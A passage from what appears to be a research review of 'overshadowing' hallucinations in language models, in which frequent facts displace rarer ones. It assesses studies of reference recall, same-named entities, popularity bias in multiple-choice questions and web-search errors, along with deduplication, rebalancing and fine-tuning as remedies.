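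The researchers also checked the largest model every 20,000 training steps to see which facts it had gained or lost. Among facts that appeared in 1 to 10 passages during an interval, it learned 8%. Among those that appeared in more than 1,000, it forgot 5.2%. Frequency helps a model learn a fact but does not guarantee that the model keeps it. But some of the apparent learning may be guesswork. If a model starts to answer "United States" to every question about a country, it will get some rare facts right without having learned them.

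How the text refers to the entities also seems to matter. For facts that appeared more than 1,000 times, the model was more often right when the passages named both the subject and the answer instead of using a pronoun or a description such as "the 47th president". If this relationship is causal, two facts with the same number of examples could differ in strength, and P would not capture the difference.

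Larger models did better on facts that appeared in at least 100 passages, but size had little effect on rarer ones. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues found that larger models learn rare tasks better, but their tasks followed general rules, and the largest model here has only 1 billion parameters.

In another test, the prompt contradicted what the model had learned, as in "The capital of France is Rome. The capital of France is". The model was less likely to answer "Rome" when the subject (France) and the original answer (Paris) had often appeared together in training. This suggests that a strong learned association can reduce the influence of words in the prompt, as in MemoTrap, where the competing information is also in the prompt. Unexpectedly, the model was more likely to give the new answer (Rome) when it had seldom appeared with the subject. If only the strength of associations mattered,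 the model should have been more likely to give the new answer when the two had often appeared together.

None of these analyses examines which wrong answers the models gave, so they do not measure overshadowing. Researchers could use the labelled text to do so by comparing, for each wrong answer, how many passages link it to the subject and how many link the correct answer to the subject. Kang and Choi made a similar comparison with simpler word counts.

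### Recall of scholarly references

*Predictable Confabulations* (May 2026) covers many more models, including recent ones, but has to estimate what was in their training data. Its authors asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. They estimated how well the training text covered a topic from the number of works on it in OpenAlex, a public index of research. The numbers ranged from 32 for preventing school dropout in rural areas to about 1.2 million for climate change. An automated service checked the 8,913 references the models produced, and each received a score from 0 to 1 for being both real and relevant. (One of the authors co-founded the checking service. The other four assessed its accuracy against human judgments, and it never approved a reference that people had judged fake.)

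For 16 models with published sizes, the researchers fitted the curve

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ N + 0.46 log₁₀ T − 5.19).

N is the number of parameters in billions, T is the number of works on the topic, and σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the formula gives a score of 0.26 on climate change and 0.04 on rural school dropout. For a 405-billion-parameter model, the scores are 0.81 and 0.35. A tenfold increase in model size raises the predicted score as much as a 1,600-fold increase in the number of works.

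Model size alone explains 42.1% of the variation in scores, and adding the topic raises this to 59.9%. Across the full set of 38 models, 37 did better on topics with more literature, with a median correlation of 0.55. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model of known size at 1.6 trillion parameters, the correlation was only 0.02 over all 24 topics. The gap between its scores on climate change (0.90) and rural school dropout (0.43) therefore exaggerates how much coverage matters for this model.

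Unlike P, T counts the works on a topic, not how often the training text mentions any one of them. A topic with a million works also gives a model far more correct references to choose from, and a request for any ten lets it choose the best known. The authors acknowledge both points. Their citation counts better reflect how often a particular fact appears. The references that Llama 3.1 8B recalled correctly had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. Larger models apparently recall works that appear less often in the training text.

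Some errors in small models resemble overshadowing. Eight of the nine political science references that Llama 3.2 1B gave were to the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years of publication. Qwen3 8B used "Smith" as a first author in all 24 topics. The topic should change the answer, but in these cases it had little effect. This is closer to answering "Dubai" to every question about location than to confusing two similar facts. The models may never have learned the less common references that "Smith" replaced.

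Models of every size sometimes cited a real work but got some of its details wrong. The study graded the accuracy of each detail but did not trace where the wrong ones came from. Checking whether they came from better-known works on the same subject would directly test for amalgamated hallucinations.

### How models represent shared names

People and places that share a name are natural cases of overlapping context. A model could confuse two of them because it never formed separate representations of them, or because it formed both and used the wrong one. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) examined the first possibility in GPT-2, three Llama models and Mistral-7B.

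The researchers gave each model sentences that mention named entities and recorded its internal representation of the last token of each name. These models process text from left to right, so the researchers entered every sentence twice and used the second mention, when the model had already processed the full sentence once. They then scored whether mentions of the same entity lay close together and apart from those of other entities, with 1 meaning complete separation.

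For ambiguous names, the summary scores ranged from about 0.8 to 0.9. In Llama-2-7B, the score rose from 0.38 before the first layer to 0.87 at layer 8 of 32. Mentions of Georgia the country and Georgia the US state were mixed together at the start, but by layer 8 the model had used the surrounding words to separate them. The models did somewhat worse when one entity had several names, scoring 0.66 to 0.8.

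These results make it less likely that models confuse namesakes because they cannot represent the difference. But the scores overstate how separate the representations are, because the researchers first reduced each one to 20 dimensions chosen to best separate the labelled entities. The network contained the information, but the model may not rely on those dimensions when it answers a question. A full sentence also offers more clues than a short question in which only a word such as "singer" distinguishes the namesakes.

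Their measure of ambiguity is also poorly suited to studying overshadowing. It is highest when a name refers to several entities equally often. With two entities, it is 0.69 for an even split but only 0.06 if 99% of mentions refer to one of them. Unbalanced names therefore count as easy cases, even though overshadowing is most likely for them. A high average could hide poor separation for the rarer namesake.

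### Historical people with identical names

Chen and Zhang (2026), in *When Names Cross Scripts*, tested whether newer models can tell namesakes apart when the prompt contains the necessary evidence. They collected names of 84 people from the Mongol world who appear in sources in different languages and scripts. A model sees two mentions and must decide whether they refer to the same person or answer that the case is ambiguous. In one condition, it sees only the names and their languages and scripts. In another, it also gets historical details from the sources for each mention, such as dates, family ties and offices.

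The August 2026 study tested three versions of GPT-5.6 (Terra, Luna and Sol), Gemini 3.7 Flash and the small open model Qwen3-8B. The main comparison covers 108 pairs. In five of them, two people have the same name, such as two women called Oghul Qaimish. Given only the names, the five models got none of these right in 25 attempts. Given the historical details, they got 24 right and declined to decide on the other.

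Chen and Zhang count "ambiguous" as a failure, which makes the score of zero look worse than it is. When a model sees only two identical names, declining to decide is arguably the best response. In the overall results, Luna, Sol and Gemini never made a wrong decision from names alone, so all 15 of their failures on these pairs were abstentions. Terra made three wrong decisions across the 108 pairs, so it abstained on at least two of these five. Qwen3-8B never abstained, so it wrongly merged all five. In total, at least 17 of the 25 failures were abstentions.

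The details also improved accuracy on the full set of 108 pairs. The four commercial models reached 99% or 100%, and Qwen3-8B rose from 75.0% to 88.0%. This is good evidence that current models can separate namesakes when a prompt provides enough information. It is only weak evidence that they would recall the right person's details from training, since the prompts supplied those details.

Qwen3-8B scored 94.4% from the historical details alone, but 88.0% when it was also given the names. All 13 errors it made with the names included were false mergers, and it had judged ten of those pairs correctly without the names. In six of the 13 cases, it claimed without support that the names were variants or transliterations of each other. In four, its explanation mentioned conflicting details, but it still answered "same".

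In these errors, the similarity between names seems to have outweighed the details that distinguish the people, much as shared context outweighs distinguishing tokens in overshadowing. However, the drop in overall accuracy was not statistically significant (p = 0.09), and the study did not test whether Qwen leaned towards the better-known person in each pair, as it would if overshadowing were the cause.

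### Famous wrong answers in multiple-choice questions

Multiple-choice questions let researchers vary how famous the wrong answers are while leaving the question and its right answer unchanged. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (Abdallah, Ali and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to 12,210 questions from four public collections. GPT-4o wrote 20 wrong answers to each question, and the researchers measured the popularity of every answer by its Wikipedia page views. They built six versions of each question with different sets of wrong answers.

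In the study's opening example, DeepSeek-V2-Lite chose Marguerite of Valois when the correct answer was the less famous Marie de' Medici. Both women married Henry IV of France, so a model could easily associate either of them with the same events. Most of the study's questions were not selected for this kind of overlap, so it tests preference for famous answers in general.

The next table shows the percentage accuracy of four of the 22 open models on 874 questions from MuSiQue, a dataset of questions that require several facts to answer.

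| Model | Random wrong answers | Three most famous wrong answers | One very famous, two moderately so | Less famous than the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 44.9 | 45.5 | 40.3 | 44.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.0 | 42.0 | 34.8 | 41.8 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 31.2 | 31.1 | 27.3 | 30.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 29.3 | 33.6 | 26.1 | 31.0 |

When all the wrong answers are famous, accuracy stays about the same for three models and rises for Gemma. It should fall if fame strongly attracts these models. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that some famous names have so little to do with the question that a model can easily rule them out. Accuracy does fall by three to six points when one wrong answer is very famous and two are moderately famous. The last column is hard to interpret because the researchers used random wrong answers whenever they had too few obscure ones.

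The paper's headline figures make the effect look stronger than this table does. The abstract says models chose popular wrong answers 66% of the time, but that figure is for DeepSeek-V2-Lite on MuSiQue, and it counts how often the model chose one of the two most famous options. Four other models ranged from 45% to 63%. The study also reports a correlation of −0.89 between being right and choosing a popular answer, but every wrong answer in this version of the test is more famous than the right one, so a strong negative correlation is unavoidable. For the same reason, it means little that 99.8% of the errors on questions the models could answer without options went to a more popular answer.

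The models' choices among the three wrong answers are more informative. Llama-3-8B was wrong on 54.5% of the questions and chose one of the two most famous wrong answers on 51.7%. Those two answers made up about 95% of its errors, compared with the 67% expected if it had spread its errors evenly. The same calculation gives 94–96% for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B, Phi-4 and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. This is the strongest sign in the study that fame matters. Still, it is odd that five such different models have nearly the same percentage, and some feature of the scoring, such as tied popularity values, may have contributed.

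Abdallah and colleagues also tried to distinguish attraction to famous answers from ignorance of the correct ones. They first asked five models the MuSiQue questions without options, then repeated the questions the models had answered correctly, this time with famous wrong answers among the options. Accuracy was only 52%. Phi-4 scored 65.0% and Gemma-2-9B 33.5%. But Gemma had scored 33.6% on the full set, so being able to answer a question without options did not improve its multiple-choice accuracy. It may have struggled with the format. Repeating the same questions with random wrong answers would show how much of the loss was due to the fame of the wrong answers.

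### Results for larger models

Among the Qwen2.5 models, accuracy rose from 37.4% at 0.5 billion parameters to 57.8% at 32 billion. Because the correlation barely changed, Abdallah and colleagues conclude that the preference for popular answers persisted. But the design makes a strong correlation unavoidable, so the stable correlation is not good evidence that size leaves the preference unchanged.

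The researchers also tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two models trained to reason before answering, o1-mini and QwQ-32B. All five are much less capable than the models of late 2026. When the wrong answers were famous, accuracy fell from 70.1% to 64.5% for o1-mini, from 65.1% to 58.7% for Claude and from 62.8% to 55.4% for Gemini. Taken at face value, these drops are better evidence of an effect than the results for the smaller models.

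However, the figures cannot all be right. The correct answer in this version is always the least famous of the four, so a model's accuracy and its rate of choosing one of the two most famous options should add up to at most 100%. For Claude, the paper gives 58.7% and 50.5%, which add up to 109.2%. The totals for Gemini and o1-mini are also above 107%. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, the study does not establish how strongly fame affects these models or whether reasoning weakens the effect.

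Other evidence is mixed. Hu and colleagues found that the models they tested made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous of the two, while Cheang and colleagues found more associated hallucinations about well-known subjects. Wikipedia page views measure a name's popularity but not how strongly a model links it to a particular question.

### Correcting for popularity

Abdallah and colleagues propose a correction called PopDebias, which reduces the probabilities of famous options after the model has produced them. It uses a small labelled sample, by default 10% of the questions, to learn how to estimate the strength of the bias, b, from the popularity of the options and the model's confidence. It then multiplies the probability of each option by

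1 − b × (popularity of the option / popularity of the most famous option)

and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A last step makes the probabilities more even but does not normally change which option ranks first.

In the paper's worked example, a model gives the most famous option a probability of 0.40 and the correct one 0.20. Their popularity scores are 0.92 and 0.35, and b is 0.732. Multiplying the famous option's probability by 0.268 gives 0.107, and multiplying the correct option's by 0.722 gives 0.144, so the correct option moves ahead.

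The correction raised accuracy by an average of 27.6 points across eight models when the wrong answers were famous. Falcon-7B's accuracy rose from 26.5% to 76.2%. Asking models to reason step by step or warning them about the bias added no more than four points. But the test strongly favours the correction because the right answer is always the least famous option, so a program could score 100% by choosing that option and ignoring the question.

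PopDebias raised accuracy by 2.2 points even when the right answer was meant to be the most famous option, so it did not simply penalise fame everywhere. But the researchers kept only questions for which they could find at least three wrong answers more famous than the right one. Ordinary exams are not filtered this way, and a trial on one would show how much of the gain remains. The correction also needs a list of options with known popularity, so it cannot be applied directly to an open question such as the one about the North Korean singer.

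### Same-named cities in web search

Many deployed systems now search the web before they answer, so an error can come from the search results instead of the training text. *Who Gets Named* (Żatuchin, 2026) documented one such case with GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Perplexity Sonar Pro and Grok 4.5. In July 2026, Żatuchin asked them to recommend estate agents, car salespeople and insurance brokers in European cities. He ran each of 120 prompts five times on every model, which produced 2,400 responses. He has a commercial interest in a company that measures how visible businesses are in AI answers, but he checked the cited pages individually and published the combined data.

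Some of the responses drew on pages about American towns that share a name with the city in the question. For questions about Warsaw, 4.7% of the citations led to local businesses in the United States, many of them car dealers in Warsaw, Indiana. The share was 1.9% for Dublin and 1.4% for Amsterdam, which also have American namesakes, and below 0.2% for Vilnius and Tallinn, which do not. Overall, 182 responses (7.6%) cited at least one such business. The error also affected which people the models recommended. Of the 119 Irish responses that appeared to name an individual, 23 did so only because of an American person or business.

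The same problem could occur when a city had no American namesake. Answers about a Tallinn dealer called Ideal Auto included pages about businesses of the same name in Wisconsin and North Dakota. The search returned these pages because the business names matched, even though the prompt specified Tallinn.

These errors look like overshadowing, but the less common meaning of the name displaces the more common one. Ordinary training text almost certainly mentions Warsaw in Poland far more often than Warsaw in Indiana, so a model relying on frequency alone should have favoured the Polish city. The search evidently returned pages about the Indiana city, perhaps because American car dealers have more pages in English that match the request. The relative frequency of the two cities in the training data would not predict such a mistake, and rebalancing that data would not necessarily prevent it.

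GPT-5.6 Sol often avoided the problem by asking which city the user meant. It did so in 66 of 105 responses about Ireland, 43 of 150 about Poland and 31 of 150 about the Netherlands, but in none of the 195 about the Baltic cities. The other three models answered without asking.

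## Trials of deduplication and rebalancing of training data

If imbalance in the training text causes overshadowing, correcting that imbalance before training should reduce overshadowing. Deduplication removes repeated text, and most developers already do it to save computing time and improve their models. Rebalancing changes how often a model trains on particular examples, for instance by repeating rare facts or skipping common ones. Researchers have tested both methods, but apparently without counting how often a common answer displaces a rarer one.

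### Exact copies, near copies and texts with the same meaning

Exact deduplication keeps one copy of each identical text. The software computes a hash of every document, a short code that is practically certain to differ if the documents do, and deletes any document whose hash matches an earlier one. Adding a comma changes the hash, so edited copies remain in the data.

Near-duplicate deduplication catches edited copies by measuring how much two documents overlap. The usual method, MinHash, splits each document into overlapping runs of several words. It then estimates the overlap s, which is the number of runs that both documents contain divided by the number that either contains. *FineWeb2* (2025), a pipeline for preparing web text in many languages, uses runs of five words and computes 14 groups of eight hash values per document. Two documents count as duplicates if all eight values match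 in at least one group, which happens with probability

1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴.

That is 5% for an overlap of 0.5, 56% for 0.7 and 92% for 0.8. The pipeline keeps one document from each cluster of duplicates.

Some developers add a slower check based on edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one document into another. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes using this check after exact hashing and a MinHash search for candidate duplicates. The developers accept some false matches for speed, and they skip the edit-distance check for some long documents and very repetitive clusters.

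These methods usually compare whole documents, so a sentence that appears in 100 otherwise different articles stays in the data 100 times. Subdocument deduplication removes repeated paragraphs, sentences or shorter strings. *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) lists how many copies to keep as a central question for this approach. That number would partly determine P, the ratio of dominant to overshadowed examples.

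Meaning-based deduplication looks for texts that state the same thing in different words. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) used it to remove test questions about facts that were in its training set. For each test question, it found up to ten training questions with similar embeddings (vectors that represent meaning), and a 72-billion-parameter model judged whether each pair asked about the same fact. This is practical for a test set but would take an enormous amount of computation for trillions of tokens of web text.

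### How deduplication changes the ratio

Suppose the training text contains 100 examples of a dominant fact and one example of a rival fact. The table shows the ratio of dominant to rival examples after each kind of deduplication, assuming the software finds every match of the kind it targets.

| The 100 dominant examples | Exact | Near-duplicate | Meaning-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of one text | 1:1 | 1:1 | 1:1 |
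| Copies of one long text with small edits | 100:1 | 1:1 | 1:1 |
| Rewordings of one fact | 100:1 | About 100:1 | 1:1 |
| Different facts with the same answer | 100:1 | 100:1 | 100:1 |

The controlled experiments used data like that in the last two rows. In the arithmetic task of Zhang and colleagues, the dominant examples include "8 is less than 11" and "number 8 is less than number 11". These sentences share no run of five words, so MinHash would keep both. Even meaning-based deduplication would keep all the unrelated "Dubai" events in the location task, because they are different facts. *Beyond Reasoning* instructs its judging model to treat questions about different subjects as distinct even if they share an answer. The experiments are therefore good evidence that imbalance matters, but they provide little evidence about whether deduplication would correct it.

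Deduplication can also make the imbalance worse. If ten websites copy the same biography of an obscure singer and journalists write 100 separate articles about a famous namesake, exact deduplication increases the imbalance from 10:1 to 100:1.

Near-duplicate removal can also delete the rarer of two facts prone to overshadowing, because the two share most of their wording. Two 200-word pages from the same template might differ only in the distinguishing word and the answer. Each page has 196 runs of five words. If the two changed words are far enough apart, the pages share 186 of the 206 different runs they contain between them, an overlap of 0.90, and the *FineWeb2* settings would match them more than 99.9% of the time. An edit-distance check would not separate them either, since only 1% of the words differ. If 100 such pages stated the dominant fact and one stated its rival, the software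 would keep one page out of 101, and the rarer fact would probably be lost.

Deduplication does not always pick at random which page to keep. For the open model *K2-V2* (2025), it favored curated documents over web crawls and recent documents over older ones. This might save a rare fact that appears in a good source. No one seems to have measured how often near-duplicate removal deletes the only statement of a fact.

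### Measured effects of deduplication

The best-established benefit of deduplication is that models copy less of their training text. In 2022, Lee and colleagues found that removing repeated strings reduced verbatim memorization about tenfold, according to the summary in *Merlin* (2026). It also reduced the overlap between training and test data by more than four percent on average. *Beyond Frequency* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) cites 2022 work by Kandpal and colleagues as evidence that deduplication reduces privacy risks.

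*Merlin* cites a 2024 study in which near copies contributed to memorization at about 0.8 times the rate of exact copies. At that rate, ten slightly edited copies would have about the same effect as eight identical ones.

However, Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that the conditions that lead a model to memorize text word for word may not be the ones that help it learn facts. A model could stop reciting an article about Kim Jong Un and still wrongly name him when asked for a North Korean singer.

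*Beyond Frequency* suggests that repetition affects some texts much more than others. The researchers tested eight Pythia models on about 10,000 sequences from their training data, giving each model 32 tokens and comparing its continuation with the original. For the largest model, the average score of memorized sequences rose only from 0.95 to 0.99 as the number of repetitions increased from 0 to 60. But the researchers classed a sequence as memorized if it scored above 0.5, so a sequence that repetition raised from 0.4 to 0.6 would move from one group to the other. Comparing repetition counts within each group therefore misses much of the effect of repetition.

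Two studies from 2026 measured how repetition affects a model's general performance. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models of 34 million to 344 million parameters on educational web text that was already deduplicated. Unrepeated documents made up 90% of the training tokens, and the other 10% came from a smaller pool that the model saw many times. They kept the total amount of training the same so they could compare, for example, 1% of the text repeated ten times with 0.01% repeated 1,000 times.

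Repetition did the most damage at intermediate numbers of repeats, about 1,400 for the smallest model and 155 for the largest. At these numbers, the repeats raised the loss on unseen text by 1.0% to 4.2% compared with training without repetition. For the largest model, this was equivalent to training with a third less computing power. If the repeats had merely been useless, the reduction would have been closer to a tenth, so they evidently harmed the model. The figure of a third depends on a curve fitted to only six models, and Chudnovsky and colleagues treat it as an estimate.

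In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) examined texts that express the same meaning in different words. They compared the gradients for 1,000 documents with those for their translations. A text's gradient is the change that training on it would make to the model's parameters. In small models, the gradients for a document and its translation could be no more alike than those for two unrelated English documents. In more capable models, they were consistently more alike. As models become more capable, they therefore treat texts with the same meaning more like copies, but ordinary deduplication doesn't remove these texts.

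Under a formula from Kazdan and colleagues, 100 rewordings of one text count as about nine unrelated texts in the independent training signal they provide if their gradients have an average similarity of 0.1, and as about two if the similarity is 0.5. The redundant examples would still matter for overshadowing because they push the parameters in the same direction, towards the dominant answer.

Both studies measured how well models predict unseen text, which can improve without any improvement on rare facts. *KSHSeek* (2025) describes an error similar to overshadowing, in which a model trained on correct data relies on shared frequent words or on the number of related documents. It names deduplication as a common remedy for errors that come from data, but does not measure overshadowing before and after deduplication. Deduplication could help when repeated copies cause the imbalance, but this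 is an inference.

### Repeating rare facts

After developers remove the repeats, they can choose how much repetition to put back. *K2-V2* describes this control as the most important benefit of near-duplicate removal, because the mix of training text no longer depends on how often websites copied each document.

The simplest form of rebalancing would show the model each overshadowed fact more often or give errors on it more weight in the loss. The earlier calculation with two facts and two answers suggests this should work. At a ratio of 100:1, counting each overshadowed example 100 times would give the two facts equal weight, and learning the distinction could then reduce the average loss by up to 0.693 nats instead of 0.056.

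Partial rebalancing might leave many errors. On the time task, Llama-2-7B's relative hallucination rate was 70.5% when dominant examples outnumbered rarer ones 100:1, and still 45.7% at 10:1. The lower ratio came from using fewer dominant examples, so adding examples of the rarer fact could have a different effect.

*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) reports the most relevant experiment on repetition. It starts from a theorem about monofacts, which are facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If a model's probabilities match the true frequencies of statements, it generates false ones at a rate that cannot be much lower than the share of monofacts. A mismatch, called miscalibration, lowers this limit. For example, with 28% monofacts and a miscalibration of 10%, the limit would be about 18%.

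Miao and Kearns deliberately introduced miscalibration by repeating some examples. They fine-tuned models on 10,000 invented biographies, each with details such as a birth date, college and employer. After two-thirds of the training, they began including a random 5% of the examples ten times in each pass. Those 500 examples then made up about a third of the training data in each pass.

In T5-Small, a model from 2019, the rate of false statements fell by about 40%. Two GPT-2 models improved by only 8–10% when the repetition came early in training, and got worse when it came late. The GPT-2 result is more relevant to current chatbots because most of them share GPT-2's basic design of predicting each token from the ones before it.

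The 40% figure also applies to text for which the models chose their own subjects. A model can make fewer false statements in such text by writing mostly about the people it saw most often, but that doesn't help someone who asks about an obscure person. On such direct questions, T5-Small's accuracy stayed roughly where it had been before the repetition began, whereas it kept improving slowly with ordinary training.

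Repeating random examples could increase overshadowing. If the repeated examples happened to state a dominant fact, its ratio to a less common fact could rise from 10:1 to 100:1. Miao and Kearns expect that repeating only the monofacts would work better, but they did not test this. A test could include pairs of similar people and count how often the model attributes one person's details to the other.

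### Training less on what the model already knows

Developers could also train less on common facts. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that temporarily leaves out strings once the model has learned them, so harder strings take up more of the training. The researchers worked mainly with artificial languages, whose grammar and string frequencies they could control, and used 18 open models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters. The method reduced memorization and made learning more even across strings, and often better on average.

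Leaving out examples the model has already learned is an attractive way to address overshadowing because nobody has to list the dominant facts. The model's own loss shows which examples it has learned. With 100 dominant examples for every overshadowed one, leaving out most of the dominant examples would mean the model sees the overshadowed one again much sooner, so later updates would have less chance to undo what it learned from that example.

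The result depends on the method's test for whether the model has learned something. Ghosh and colleagues say that memorization begins when a model's loss on a string falls below the lowest loss it could have reached without training on that string. For an overshadowed fact, this threshold is very high, because a model that never saw the fact would confidently predict the dominant answer. Even a slight improvement would count as memorization, and a method that applied the definition strictly would drop the fact while the model still got it wrong. A fixed loss threshold, which they also consider as a measure, would avoid this problem.

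### Adding paraphrases and pruning facts

Paraphrasing a rare fact is probably a better way to strengthen it than repeating one sentence. In experiments by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, models improved least when trained on lists of facts, even though they went through the lists more often than the varied documents because the lists formed a smaller dataset with the same share of each training batch. The lists also differed from the documents in style, which may account for some of the gap.

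If a fact appears once in the training data, adding nine good paraphrases of it would reduce the ratio of dominant to rare examples from 100:1 to 10:1. No trial appears to have done this while keeping the number of dominant examples constant and counting how often the model gives the dominant answer. The paraphrases would also need to differ substantially from one another. Kazdan and colleagues found that the number of closely similar documents began to rise faster than expected once a collection reached a certain size, which was about ten times smaller for a machine-written collection than for ordinary web text.

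Pruning takes the opposite approach and removes facts so that the rest fit within the model's limited capacity. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random sequences and estimated that they can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. *Predictable Confabulations* cites an earlier estimate of about 2 bits per parameter for facts. A model with 110 million parameters could therefore hold roughly 28 to 50 megabytes of information.

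Ye, Feldman and Talwar (2026), in *Cram Less to Fit More*, found that when the training data contain more facts than a model can hold, the model memorizes fewer facts than its capacity allows. The shortfall is worse when some facts appear much more often than others. Their method uses the training loss to select data with fewer facts and more even frequencies. In a test with Wikipedia text, a 110-million-parameter model trained from scratch on the selected data memorized 1.3 times as many facts about entities as it did with standard training, matching a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on all the text.

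*Cram Less to Fit More* provides the strongest evidence that rebalancing can help a model recall more facts, and it tested this in pretraining instead of fine-tuning. According to a lay summary, the method skips facts the model cannot learn and gives more emphasis to rarer ones that it can, without harming general language ability. But recalling more facts overall does not mean that every rare fact benefits. If the method skips an overshadowed fact because the model has trouble learning it, the dominant answer has no competitor left. Ye and colleagues counted the facts that models recalled but did not track which wrong answers they gave for the others.

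Small adjustments may also have no visible effect. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026) explains that a model with limited capacity can suddenly shift that capacity from one source of text to another as their proportions change. Doubling the share of rare facts might produce no visible change, while tripling it could make the model learn many of them at once, so a trial at a single ratio could be misleading.

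### What rebalancing can cost

How often something appears in training data is useful information. Most people who ask about Warsaw mean the Polish capital, and a model that had seen Warsaw, Indiana equally often would have less reason to assume so. Frequent copying can also be a sign that a text is useful. *FineWeb2* recorded the size of each cluster of duplicates and used it to decide which documents to repeat. This improved results even in languages where deduplication had brought little or no benefit.

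For the same reason, removing repeated text can weaken a model's recall of facts it learned through repetition. Weaker models may need the repetition most. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) compared models of different designs and sizes trained on the same text. Most did about equally well on frequent facts but differed notably on infrequent ones. The number of copies needed to learn a fact could therefore vary between models.

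Developers also cannot list the rare facts in advance. Zhang and colleagues reject the standard methods for unbalanced classes for this reason in the 2024 paper. Developers can adjust the weights of a classifier's fixed set of labels, but for a language model they would need a list of every condition that might overshadow another. Methods based on the loss don't need such a list, but a high loss can also come from a typing error, a random serial number or a false statement. Giving more weight to all high-loss examples would teach the model some of these errors and random strings too.

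Miao and Kearns warn that a model may also start mentioning repeated facts in unrelated answers, and they advise developers to check carefully which examples they repeat. They leave open whether heavy repetition would harm skills that depend on general rules, such as arithmetic.

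## Trials of fine-tuning on rare or confused facts

Fine-tuning costs far less than repeating pretraining with better data, and developers can apply it to a model that already makes overshadowing errors. They could use it to teach the model the overshadowed fact, train it to use a fact it has already stored, or train it to decline questions where it tends to confuse two facts. Each aim needs different training examples.

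To teach a fact, developers write questions with the right answer, preferably in many wordings. To bring out stored facts, they can use questions about other facts the model knows, because the aim is to make it use the whole question. A contrastive pair could serve both aims. It consists of two prompts that differ only in the distinguishing tokens:

- "A famous leader in North Korea is", with the answer "Kim Jong Un"
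- "A famous singer in North Korea is", with the answer "Hyon Song Wol"

A model can answer both questions correctly only if its answer depends on the word "leader" or "singer". To train a model to decline to answer, developers pair questions it gets wrong with a reply such as "I don't know". They also include questions it gets right, with the usual answers, so that it doesn't refuse everything.

### Familiar and unfamiliar facts

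Two studies from 2024 found that teaching a model new facts can make it worse at using old ones. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) sorted facts by how reliably a model recalled them under different prompts before fine-tuning. The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than familiar ones. As it learned them, its wrong answers about things it had known before increased roughly linearly. Stopping the training early or removing the unknown facts limited the damage, but neither helps developers who want to teach those facts. Including facts that the model recalled under some prompts but not others was also useful, and many overshadowed facts may belong to this group.

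Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, proposed a mechanism based on a simplified transformer. Training on a fact that the model has stored strongly tends to increase its attention to the subject of the question, while training on a weakly stored fact tends to reduce it. Either change applies to all questions about the same relation, whatever their subject. For example, training on the birthplaces of obscure singers could make the model pay less attention to the name in any question about a birthplace. In overshadowing terms, the name is the distinguishing part of the question and loses its influence, so the model would give a plausible but wrong birthplace even if it had stored the right one.

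Kaplan and colleagues recreated Gekhman and colleagues' experiment with newer models. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 familiar and 8,000 unknown facts, then tested it on other familiar facts. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Parameters trained | Unknown facts in the training data | Familiar facts not in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| All | 94.6 | 78.0 |
| MLPs only | 94.1 | 78.2 |
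| Attention only | 1.0 | 93.1 |
| All, with familiar facts only | – | 95.8 |

When the researchers trained only the attention layers, the model learned the question format but almost none of the new facts, and it kept most of the old ones. This could suit developers who only want the model to use what it has stored. Training the MLPs alone did as much damage as training everything, which complicates the explanation based on attention, because the damage can occur without changes to the attention parameters. Attention to the subject could still fall, though, because training the MLPs changes the information that the attention heads receive.

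Kaplan and colleagues also found that self-distillation can teach a model new facts with less forgetting of old ones. They trained the model on familiar facts for one pass and saved a frozen copy. They then trained it on all the facts, with a penalty for moving away from the copy's output probabilities. Accuracy on the familiar test facts fell by about 2 points from its peak, compared with 15 points under ordinary fine-tuning, and the model learned nearly as many new facts. On Alpaca, a more typical set of instructions and responses, the drop was 1.7 points instead of 7.4.

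Self-distillation might work less well for overshadowed facts. The frozen copy would give the dominant wrong answer a high probability, so the penalty would push the model back towards that answer. This effect is probably weaker for an unknown fact with no dominant wrong answer, because the copy would spread its probability over several answers.

### New facts about invented people

*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (Dang, Hu and colleagues, 2025; Findings of the ACL, July 2026) introduced Biography-Reasoning, a dataset designed to control exactly what a model knew before fine-tuning. It describes 3,000 invented people, each with a birth year, death year, field of study and university. The researchers first trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on biographies of 2,000 of them, then used half of these 2,000 for fine-tuning and kept the other half for testing. The remaining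 1,000 people were new to the model at the fine-tuning stage.

The researchers fine-tuned one version of the model only on questions about familiar people. For each of four other versions, they replaced the familiar people with unknown ones in the questions about one attribute. The next table compares accuracy, in percent, on that attribute for the test people, whose biographies the model had already seen.

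| Attribute | Fine-tuned on familiar people | Fine-tuned on unknown people |
|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 54.9 | 25.2 |
| Death year | 65.0 | 32.2 |
| Field of study | 51.9 | 24.4 |
| University | 44.2 | 17.9 |

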